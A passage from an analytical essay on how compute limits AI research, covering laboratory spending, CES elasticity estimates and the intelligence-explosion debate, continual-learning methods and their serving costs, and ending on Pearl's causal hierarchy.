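Brunborg's lookup table is a less clear case. It records which tokens followed each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text, and the model learns how much weight to give this information. On some passages from books such as *Moby-Dick*, the loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19, though Brunborg says most of the overall gain came from ordinary phrases and standard text. A lookup table can be useful in a real product, but a low loss on text the table already contains is little evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem.

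The same difficulty affects much larger models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using this kind of loss to compare models from different companies. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reasoning and later stages of training. The comparison is less exact because the models split text into tokens differently, but a laboratory that kept only the changes that reduced this loss would have missed most of that progress.

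## How far research computing limits the large laboratories

A speedrun contestant can test an idea for a few dollars. At a large laboratory, an experiment on a model close in size to its best one can cost millions, so computing is more likely to limit research there. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on cloud computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $1.8 billion to inference, mostly for customers. The final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost only about $500 million.

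### What the research budget pays for

These figures are rough. Press reports said that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. The reports relied on documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were forecasts. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive of the final runs, Epoch AI multiplied the number of GPUs (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price per GPU ($1.50 to $3). The lowest values give about $130 million and the highest about $1.2 billion.

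Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 22.6% of the research and development compute budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

The rest covers experiments, models that the companies never released, and text that existing models generated for training. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, because researchers have to fix errors and restart failed jobs. Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

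Anthropic's filing to go public provides newer figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses it to break down the company's spending for the first half of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the 2025 total at $7.33 billion, three times the 2024 figure. Epoch AI had earlier estimated $6.8 billion for 2025 from press reports, which suggests that its similar method for OpenAI was roughly accurate.

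| Company and period | All compute | Serving paying customers | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion, including free users | About $5 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.02 billion | At least $1.20 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $2.38 billion | At least $5.93 billion |

Anthropic said in the filing that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. It took in nearly $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent serving paying customers, yet it used about two thirds of its compute for other things. The company evidently values research compute highly, though these figures don't show how much more progress another billion dollars would buy.

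An inference chip that took over work for customers would also free only a limited amount of computing for research. On these figures, even if serving customers needed no computing and Anthropic could move all the freed capacity to research, its research compute would rise by about half.

### A formula for research output

Economists often use a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function to describe how two inputs combine. Applied to AI research, it is

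F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

F is research output per year, K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights, and a laboratory then gets ten times as much labour with the same compute. If σ is 2, output is

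(0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3.

If σ is 1, output is √10, or about 3.2. If σ is 0.5, it is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. If compute also rises tenfold, output rises tenfold in all three cases.

The elasticity matters much more when labour grows a lot. These are the speeds the formula gives with equal weights and unchanged compute:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
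|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 320 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 25,000 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps research output however much labour is added. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and more labour can make up for missing compute indefinitely.

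### What cheaper inference adds

Once AI agents do much of the thinking and coding, a laboratory can buy cognitive labour by running more of them. If the price of inference fell tenfold, the top of the yearly range that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the same money would buy about ten times the AI labour. Experiment compute would stay the same, so with an elasticity of 0.5 research would speed up by a factor of 1.8. A chip that made both agents and experiments ten times cheaper would speed up research by a factor of ten.

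The laboratory could also spend less on agents and more on experiments. Suppose it starts with $50 million for each, and inference becomes ten times cheaper. At an elasticity of 0.5, the best division is about $76 million for experiments and $24 million for agents. That provides 1.5 times the experiment compute and 4.8 times the labour, and output rises by a factor of 2.3. This is more than unlimited labour would achieve with the original experiment budget. The gain depends on the laboratory being able to buy more training chips with the money it saves, which is difficult during a shortage.

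Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of METR's agent runs, which left much less to save on inference. Reinforcement learning is an exception, because cheaper inference can also make the experiments cheaper.

### Estimating the elasticity from laboratory budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and research compute for the output it wanted. In that case,

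ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

where H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If people become more expensive relative to compute and companies respond by using much more compute per person, σ must be high.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour was 2.58. At that value, if wages doubled relative to compute prices, a company would use about six times as much research compute per employee. Compute and labour would be good substitutes, so a large increase in AI labour could speed up research a great deal without new chips.

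The second estimate measured compute by the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest model. The result was −0.10, which is theoretically impossible but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

The estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If compute becomes four times cheaper over a few years, wages stay the same and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at 1% of the size of that run costs 25 times as much as before. A laboratory that keeps running such experiments appears to substitute compute for labour when compute is measured in raw operations, because it buys much more as the price falls. When compute is measured in large experiments, the same spending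 suggests that the laboratory can't do without them, because it keeps buying them even though they have become much more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu point out that adding the size of the largest training run should not change the result if the first version is right. It changed the result completely, which counts against the first version. But the second version, which includes training run size, has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant.

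That ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that final runs were about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the elasticity, because the constant term in the equation would absorb it. But the elasticity could be biased if the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024, and laboratories probably did change how much they experimented in that period.

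The other data are thin too, with 27 observations in all. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Neither number is reliable enough to decide the question. The paper does narrow the question to whether researchers need large experiments or can learn enough from small ones. Muon, which came out of the speedrun, suggests that small ones are sometimes enough.

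### When AI research could feed on itself

The elasticity also affects whether AI systems that improve AI software could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. Whitfill and Wu describe the growth of algorithm quality, A, as

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ.

Here θ is a constant, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for the losses when many researchers work in parallel. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement gets harder to find as algorithms improve. Once AI systems can do a researcher's whole job, better algorithms also let the same inference chips run more of these systems, so L grows with A.

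If σ is below 1, fixed experiment compute caps F, and growth becomes explosive only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive if φ + λ exceeds 1, and they consider the evidence on this condition mixed.

Neither condition depends on the amount of inference hardware. In this model, faster inference chips would give a laboratory more AI researchers from the start, which could make an explosion happen sooner, but they could not cause one where the condition fails.

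### Epoch AI's objection and Davidson's reply

Epoch AI argued that computing would probably stop a software explosion early. It had no estimate of σ for AI research, so it pointed to other industries, where labour and capital tend to be complements. One estimate of σ for American manufacturing is 0.7. At roughly that value and with equal weights, AI software could never improve more than about six times faster than today, however many AI researchers a laboratory ran.

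Forethought researcher Tom Davidson answers this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He accepts that experiments need compute but doubts that evidence from manufacturing is a good guide to AI research. Manufacturing studies often cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could increase cognitive labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of having more workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

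Studies that cover longer periods tend to find elasticities closer to 1, apparently because firms have time to reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that AI systems thinking very fast could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since finding out which way of organising research works may require experiments.

He also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for research experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. A sceptic can reply that useful experiments have to grow with the largest model. If the new method makes the largest model better without making it smaller, the chips can run only as many experiments near that size as before.

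Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The world can therefore run fewer experiments at close to full size than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument that progress doesn't strictly require large experiments, but the number of researchers also grew in those years, and progress might have been faster with more large experiments. Whitfill and Wu can't settle this with their data because they assume that the number of such experiments is constant.

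Davidson's other main argument is that the low elasticities imply limits on the pace of progress that are hard to believe. An elasticity of 0.5 would mean that a limitless supply of brilliant researchers could only double the pace. Davidson thinks they could do far better by designing experiments well, stopping bad ones early, working at smaller scales and improving every part of the software. He finds a limit below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, which puts his preferred elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. Some improvements, such as better software around an existing model, also need few large experiments, and a laboratory could concentrate on those.

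He argues that in that range, computing would slow an explosion only in its later stages. The formula partly supports this. With a thousand times the labour, research would go ten times faster at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times faster at 1. That threefold difference is already substantial, but tenfold progress would still be dramatic. With 100,000 times the labour, research would go 20 times faster at 0.83 and 320 times faster at 1.

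Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could produce a gain equal to 100,000 times more training compute within a year. He calls this estimate very tentative, and it is compatible with much of Epoch AI's scepticism.

Both sides apply the CES formula without accounting for the difficulty of dividing research among very many workers. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of AI researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the difficulty of dividing the work could delay or even prevent such an explosion. If he is right, a laboratory may gain more from making each agent ten times faster than from running ten times as many, which would favour low-latency chips over cheap ones.

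### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would give the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. The company would have enough extra compute to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

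The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster and stressed how uncertain they were. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so having more people to design experiments would not help much.

If the CES formula has equal weights and the 900-fold increase counts fully as extra labour, a twofold speedup implies an elasticity of about 0.5 and a twentyfold one about 0.93. The low guesses, though made by people who do this work, are therefore well below the speeds Davidson considers plausible.

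The researchers mostly agreed that agents could code and analyse experiments faster, but disagreed about how much agents could improve the choice of experiments. One thought that good researchers already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another thought a few experiments provide most of the value, so better selection might find more of them. Some also expected gains from catching subtle mistakes, including experiments that turn out to address the wrong question.

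Faster coding would speed up small experiments most, because writing their code takes longer than running them. But one researcher warned that some methods that work on large models might not have helped smaller ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tested it only on the smaller models could have discarded a method that later became very important.

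Other work needs less compute. One researcher said that a shortage of skilled people limits fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular use) more than a shortage of chips does. Slow data collection in the physical world limits robotics, and neither thinking nor computing can replace it.

These interviews took place in March 2024, when AI agents could do little research by themselves. The interviewers found the five people through their own contacts and say this group probably expected faster progress than most AI researchers did.

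### DeepSeek and other laboratories with fewer chips

DeepSeek, the Chinese company in Whitfill and Wu's data, made notable algorithmic progress with far fewer chips than its American rivals. It devised the reinforcement learning method GRPO, for example. This is evidence that a good research team can partly make up for a shortage of computing power.

It is weaker evidence that leading laboratories could manage with less research computing. A company slightly behind the leaders can read their publications, train on text from their models and avoid approaches that have already failed. If this lets it run fewer experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of its budget. Denain and Wu found some support for this at MiniMax but little at Z.ai, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

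The price of one final run leaves out much of the cost of developing a model, though people sometimes compare that price at a company like DeepSeek with an American laboratory's whole budget. At Z.ai, total research and development compute costs about eight times as much as the final runs, and at MiniMax it costs more than four times as much. DeepSeek's ratio could be different.

### AI labour and progress in 2026

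Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending had recently been doubling about every month.

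If an hour of agent work were as useful as an hour of human work, cognitive labour would have risen to 4.1 times the human amount. With fixed compute and equal weights, the CES formula gives a speedup of 1.6 at an elasticity of 0.5 and a speedup of 2.3 at an elasticity of 2. The value of an agent's hour is unknown, and running time is a poor measure of it, because an agent can spend an hour on a task that a person would finish in ten minutes, or do a person's full day of work in an hour.

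The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, shows no sign of such a jump so far. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 15 points a year, close to the rate since early 2024.

The steady trend is weak evidence of how much chips or AI labour contribute. OpenAI began releasing Astra at most about three months after agents there started running for more hours than people worked, so much of the research behind it probably came before that change. AI labour might also have sped up research just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Equal gains on the index need not reflect equal amounts of research progress, because going from 150 to 166 may require more new ideas than going from 134 to 150 did.

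OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A laboratory with more chips, more staff, better methods and more AI agents will probably improve its models, but its results don't show how much each of these helped.

The CES formula has the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a laboratory's AI labour and experiment compute grew at those rates, its research output would rise 3.3-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 3.5-fold with an elasticity of 2. That difference is too small to detect in an index of model ability. The effect of the elasticity would be detectable only if one input grew much faster than the other for some time.

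### Experiments with randomised compute budgets

Some economists who study how much compute limits software progress have proposed measuring it by giving a laboratory's research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Randomisation matters because managers normally give more chips to the projects they think are most promising, which makes chips look more useful than they are.

A good version of the experiment would give four groups of similar teams the same problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a set level. The first group would have the normal budget, the second would have ten times the budget for running agents, the third would have ten times the compute for experiments, and the fourth would have both increases. If agents did nearly all the cognitive work, and agents and experiment compute had equal weights, either increase alone would raise output 1.8 times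 at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 4.3 times at an elasticity of 2. A fifth group could run the normal number of agents on chips that generate text ten times faster, which would separate the value of low latency from the value of more agents.

The teams would have to keep their discoveries to themselves during the trial, or a good idea from a team with more computing would soon improve the results of a team with less. The laboratory would also need many teams, especially if a few lucky ideas account for most of the progress. It should then test the improvements on larger models.

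The experiments need not be prohibitively expensive. Giving 20 teams $1 million each in experiment compute and another 20 teams $10 million each would cost $220 million, less than 4% of what Anthropic spent on research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026. Testing the resulting methods at the scale of a leading model would cost much more, and only a few companies have enough chips to do it.

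## Learning that continues after training

Laboratories could use extra research compute to look for abilities that current models lack. One candidate is continual learning, which means learning during use without losing old abilities. A new employee usually gets better at a job over several months. But a language model's weights stay the same after release, so anything it works out with one user is lost unless other software saves it.

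*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes two ways for an agent to learn from experience. Training can update the model's weights, or the harness can keep information such as notes and past attempts between tasks. An agent can also combine the two.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Further training can damage a network in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, the network loses old skills, because the same weights serve many tasks and a change that helps with a new one can spoil an old one. For example, a model might get worse at German tax law after learning French tax law. In loss of plasticity, the network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new, so a model that has learned the tax law of fifty countries might be unable to learn another country's.

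Developers usually avoid both problems by discarding the old network and training a new one on the old and new data together. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out that this can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

### Thousands of image tasks in a row

Psychologists described loss of plasticity in artificial networks around 2000, but researchers had only recently begun to study it in modern deep networks. Dohare and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, tested it on ImageNet, the photographs from AlexNet's contest. They paired the 1,000 categories to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks didn't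 get harder, so a falling score meant the network was losing its ability to learn.

With ordinary backpropagation, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did only slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some settings it did worse.

The problem also appeared in other tests. A larger network learned to recognise 100 categories of object, adding five at a time while still practising the old ones. It was at first more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but it began to lose this advantage after 40 categories and was 5% less accurate by the end. In another test, a simulated walking robot failed to adapt when the friction of the floor changed. Even on an unchanging floor, it improved for about 3 million steps and then got much worse.

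Many units in the networks had become inactive or too similar to one another. The random weights of a new network give it variety to build on, but long training gradually removes that variety.

The remedy, continual backpropagation, puts some of it back. The software keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness:

usefulness = |the unit's output| × (the sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights).

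Continual backpropagation occasionally resets the least useful unit by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset doesn't disturb what the network already does. It then protects the unit from another reset until the unit has had time to become useful. In a layer of 512 units, this meant one reset about every 200 training steps. With this method, the network kept its ability to learn through all 5,000 tasks in the image test.

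Penalising large weights also helped in many cases, as did adding small random changes to all the weights. Dropout, which had reduced AlexNet's overfitting, made the loss of plasticity worse.

The remedy needed very little extra computation, and a faster chip running ordinary backpropagation would only have reached the 2,000th task sooner. But compute had an indirect effect, because the research itself needed a lot of it. Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training a single network, and that better hardware had made this feasible for older kinds of network. For large language models, it still required far too much computation.

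The image test measured only how well the network learned each new task. It didn't check whether the network could still tell cats from houses 2,000 tasks later, so it doesn't show that the remedy prevents forgetting. Loss of plasticity may not occur after only a few tasks, so it is unclear how much it would affect a language model given a few rounds of further training.

### Storing new facts in a few memory slots

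Recent work on language models has concentrated on forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce it by changing only a few weights at a time. They replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-weight design with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model looks up the slots that best match it.

A new fact may use some slots that the model also needs for grammar or other general purposes. The method therefore gives each slot a score:

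score = (share of current lookups that use the slot) × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1)),

where B is the number of batches in a sample of general text and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. The team used 1,000 batches. If all of them used a slot, its score is zero, because ln(1) = 0. If only nine did, the second factor is ln(1,001 / 10), or about 4.6. Training then changes only the slots with the highest scores, 500 of them in the test on single facts.

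In that test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, and the team then measured its score on a separate set of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, reduced that score by 89%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, reduced it by 71%. Sparse memory finetuning reduced it by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts as it did with the other two methods.

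The model was small, and the tests of new learning covered only facts, which may be easier to keep separate than skills such as debugging. The method also needed a model trained with memory slots from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds slots to models that have already been trained, again with little forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning made the same models much worse at GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

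### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for the cause of forgetting by training dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. Some versions learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, and others by reinforcement learning. Both methods produced similar improvements at the new task, but scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting.

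The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task. The researchers measured this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = average of ln(p_old / p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the old and new models give to an answer, and the average is over answers that the old model would give. The divergence is zero if training has changed no probabilities. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the size of the change in the weights was a much worse predictor.

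The image network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct output for an even one. Suppose it is shown a 4 and usually outputs "4" or "8". Reinforcement learning makes those outputs more likely, because they are correct and the network already produces them. An imitation dataset might instead train it to output "0", which is also correct but requires a much larger change. When the researchers chose the correct labels that required the smallest change, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original model therefore seems to matter more than using rewards. The researchers didn't test this on the largest models, and they don't know why a larger change causes more forgetting.

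Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers, which many jobs lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only examples of good answers. The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student writes an answer after seeing only the question, while the teacher also sees an example. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. On a tool-use task, before this training, the model solved 42% of the problems without an example and all of them with a suitable one, so the teacher's answers were worth learning from.

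A single model learned three skills in turn this way without losing the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill got worse once training moved on to the next. The team also taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training:

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
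| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Looking up the right article each time | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid, where the model has to combine facts from several articles.

Larger models benefited more from self-distillation. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. Larger models are better at learning from an example in the prompt, which makes them better teachers. More compute therefore helped directly here, but only once researchers had a method that could use it.

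The method also needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long, because the student model has to generate its own answers. If generation accounts for all the extra time, a chip that generated text ten times faster would cut this to about 1.3 times as long. Some forgetting remains, and Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to use the method for bigger changes, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it didn't already do so.

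### Memories that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning*, a 2025 Google paper by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, proposes a different network design. It compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. A transformer uses attention to take account of each new token immediately, but its feedforward blocks, which store much of its long-term knowledge, don't change after training.

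The new design replaces each of these blocks with several that update at different rates. In a hypothetical example, one block might change every 500 tokens, another every 5,000 and a third every 50,000. The fastest block adapts quickly but forgets quickly. The slower blocks may still hold information it has lost and can help restore some of it. Only the blocks due for an update need to change at any time, which limits the computation required.

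Behrouz and colleagues built a model named Hope on this principle and report promising results in tests that include learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar text. They also used the idea to extend Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, but warn that this version may be too slow for large networks.

### Why this gap might block general intelligence

Voss and Jovanović argued in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) that human-level intelligence requires learning in real time and throughout life. They thought it extremely unlikely that language models could reach it with minor improvements, and doubted that hardware was the main bottleneck. They were promoting their own rival design and gave no experimental evidence for these claims. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but most still don't update their weights during use.

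David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating human data can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They think future agents will need to act over long periods and learn from the consequences.

In his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people are useful at work largely because they learn the context of a job and improve with practice, while a language model stays roughly as good as it was on the first day. Some skills are hard to learn from even good written notes, and he compares giving a model better instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and telling the next pupil in writing what went wrong.

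In the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) objects that with prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval, people still decide how the system adapts. The objection is weaker if agents can learn to make those decisions themselves.

Genewein and colleagues raise a different problem with their thought experiment about a model that knows only pre-Newtonian science. Such a model could remember every astronomical observation it ever saw and still lack the concept of universal gravitation. Better memory alone would not remove this barrier to abstraction. Learning from experience might help if the model could invent concepts and test them, but the experiments on forgetting and plasticity did not measure that ability.

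### Whether notes and long contexts are enough

A model may not need to change its weights to learn on the job. It could keep past work in a long context, write notes for itself or retrieve old documents. In the natural-disaster test, giving the model the right article every time worked slightly better than the best training method, but a real search system would sometimes fail to find that article.

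*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly. It tested an agent built on a 9-billion-weight model on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent could learn only from its own attempts and the feedback on them. The researchers scored its first attempts at each task before it had learned anything from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

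| How the agent learned | Average success |
|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Successful past attempts kept in the context | 49.4% |
| Past attempts in the context and reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Keeping past attempts in the context helped far more than changing the weights. The agents no longer had to rediscover how each setting worked, and in the app tasks they almost stopped looking up documentation. But they also skipped useful checks, and in the database tasks they increasingly submitted an answer without running any queries. Adding reinforcement learning brought back many of these checks.

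That combination was only 2.2 points better than using the context alone, a small gain given the variation between runs. Self-distillation did poorly, which is also a reason not to expect too much from Shenfeld and colleagues' method, though the agents here had no expert examples to learn from.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) supports the case for notes. An agent that kept a memory of feedback and corrections, with no change to its weights, succeeded 2.6 times as often as one that searched a fixed set of documents. The memory also remained useful when the researchers gave it to a different model, so a company could keep its notes when it switched to a newer model.

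*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on an adversarial task, where changing the weights helped more with later tasks and caused less forgetting than keeping experience in the context. The better method therefore seems to depend on the task.

Which method works better may also depend on how long the agent keeps working. Mirtaheri and colleagues used series of only 21 to 44 tasks, far fewer than an employee completes in six months. A context has limited room, so eventually it can't hold all the old experience along with the new. On the longest series, the 44 database tasks, reinforcement learning did about as well as keeping experience in the context. A better test of Patel's argument would give agents thousands of related tasks and check whether agents that keep notes stop improving before agents whose weights change.

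Frequent retraining is another option. A developer could release a new model every month, trained on the previous month's work. This would suit general knowledge, but it wouldn't help an agent that learns a customer's preferences on Monday and needs them on Tuesday. Many customers also wouldn't want their private data in a model that everyone uses.

Cheaper computing makes all these substitutes more practical. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could keep falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, an agent that now spends $1,000 a month rereading its notes would spend about $4 a month after four years. The saving could be smaller if the agent used a larger model or kept more notes. If notes turn out to be enough, cheap inference could provide much of the benefit expected from continual learning without a new training method.

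### The cost of giving each user different weights

If notes aren't enough, a model may need to learn different things for different users, which would make it more expensive to run. Serving a language model is cheap partly because many users share the same weights. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which reads 15,400 gigabytes a second, could produce at most a total of about 61,600 tokens a second for 200 users sharing 50 gigabytes of weights.

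If each of the 200 users had a separate copy of the weights, the chip would have to read 10,000 gigabytes to give each user one token. It could do this only about 1.5 times a second, so the total would fall to 308 tokens a second. The system would also need to store all 200 copies.

LoRA avoids most of this cost. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, it trains two narrow matrices, B and A, and the layer uses

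W + BA.

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, so this adapter contains 2dr numbers instead of d². With d = 4,096 and r = 32, the value Mirtaheri and colleagues used, the adapter is 1/64 the size of the original matrix. For the whole model, each user would need about 0.8 gigabytes of extra weights if the adapters used the same number format.

Keeping experience in the context also uses memory, because each user has a separate key-value cache. The following speeds are upper limits for 200 users, based only on how fast the chip can read its memory:

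| What differs for each user | Data read for one token each | Tokens a second per user | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 gigabytes | 308 | 61,600 |
| A small adapter | 206 gigabytes | 75 | 14,900 |
| A 10-gigabyte cache | 2,050 gigabytes | 7.5 | 1,500 |
| All the weights | 10,000 gigabytes | 1.5 | 308 |

By this measure, a long context can take far more resources to use than an adapter. Retrieving only a few relevant notes avoids most of this extra use, and notes don't need training. An adapter takes extra compute to train, and its small size limits how much it can learn. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that LoRA forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning but also learns less.

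Memory slots might be a good compromise. In the model Lin and colleagues tested, the slots used for one token contained about 33,000 numbers, compared with 50 million in the block they replaced. Giving each user some personal slots would therefore add little data for the chip to read, but the chip would still need enough writable memory to store them.

The Taalas HC1 has its main weights fixed in the circuit, so it can learn only through small adapters. Taalas says it needs two months to produce a new chip, and a model that updated its main weights every day would change about 60 times in that period.

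## Reasoning about cause and effect

An agent that learns while it works has to work out what its own actions change. It can't always do this by noticing which things happen together, because different causes can produce the same observations. More computing doesn't remove that ambiguity, so some causal questions can't be answered just by using faster chips.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates these levels with medical examples. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the website of Pearl's department, describes what the upper two levels require.

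| Level | Activity | Example | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? | Observations |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | A randomised trial, or a causal model to use with the observations |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | A model of the underlying mechanisms |

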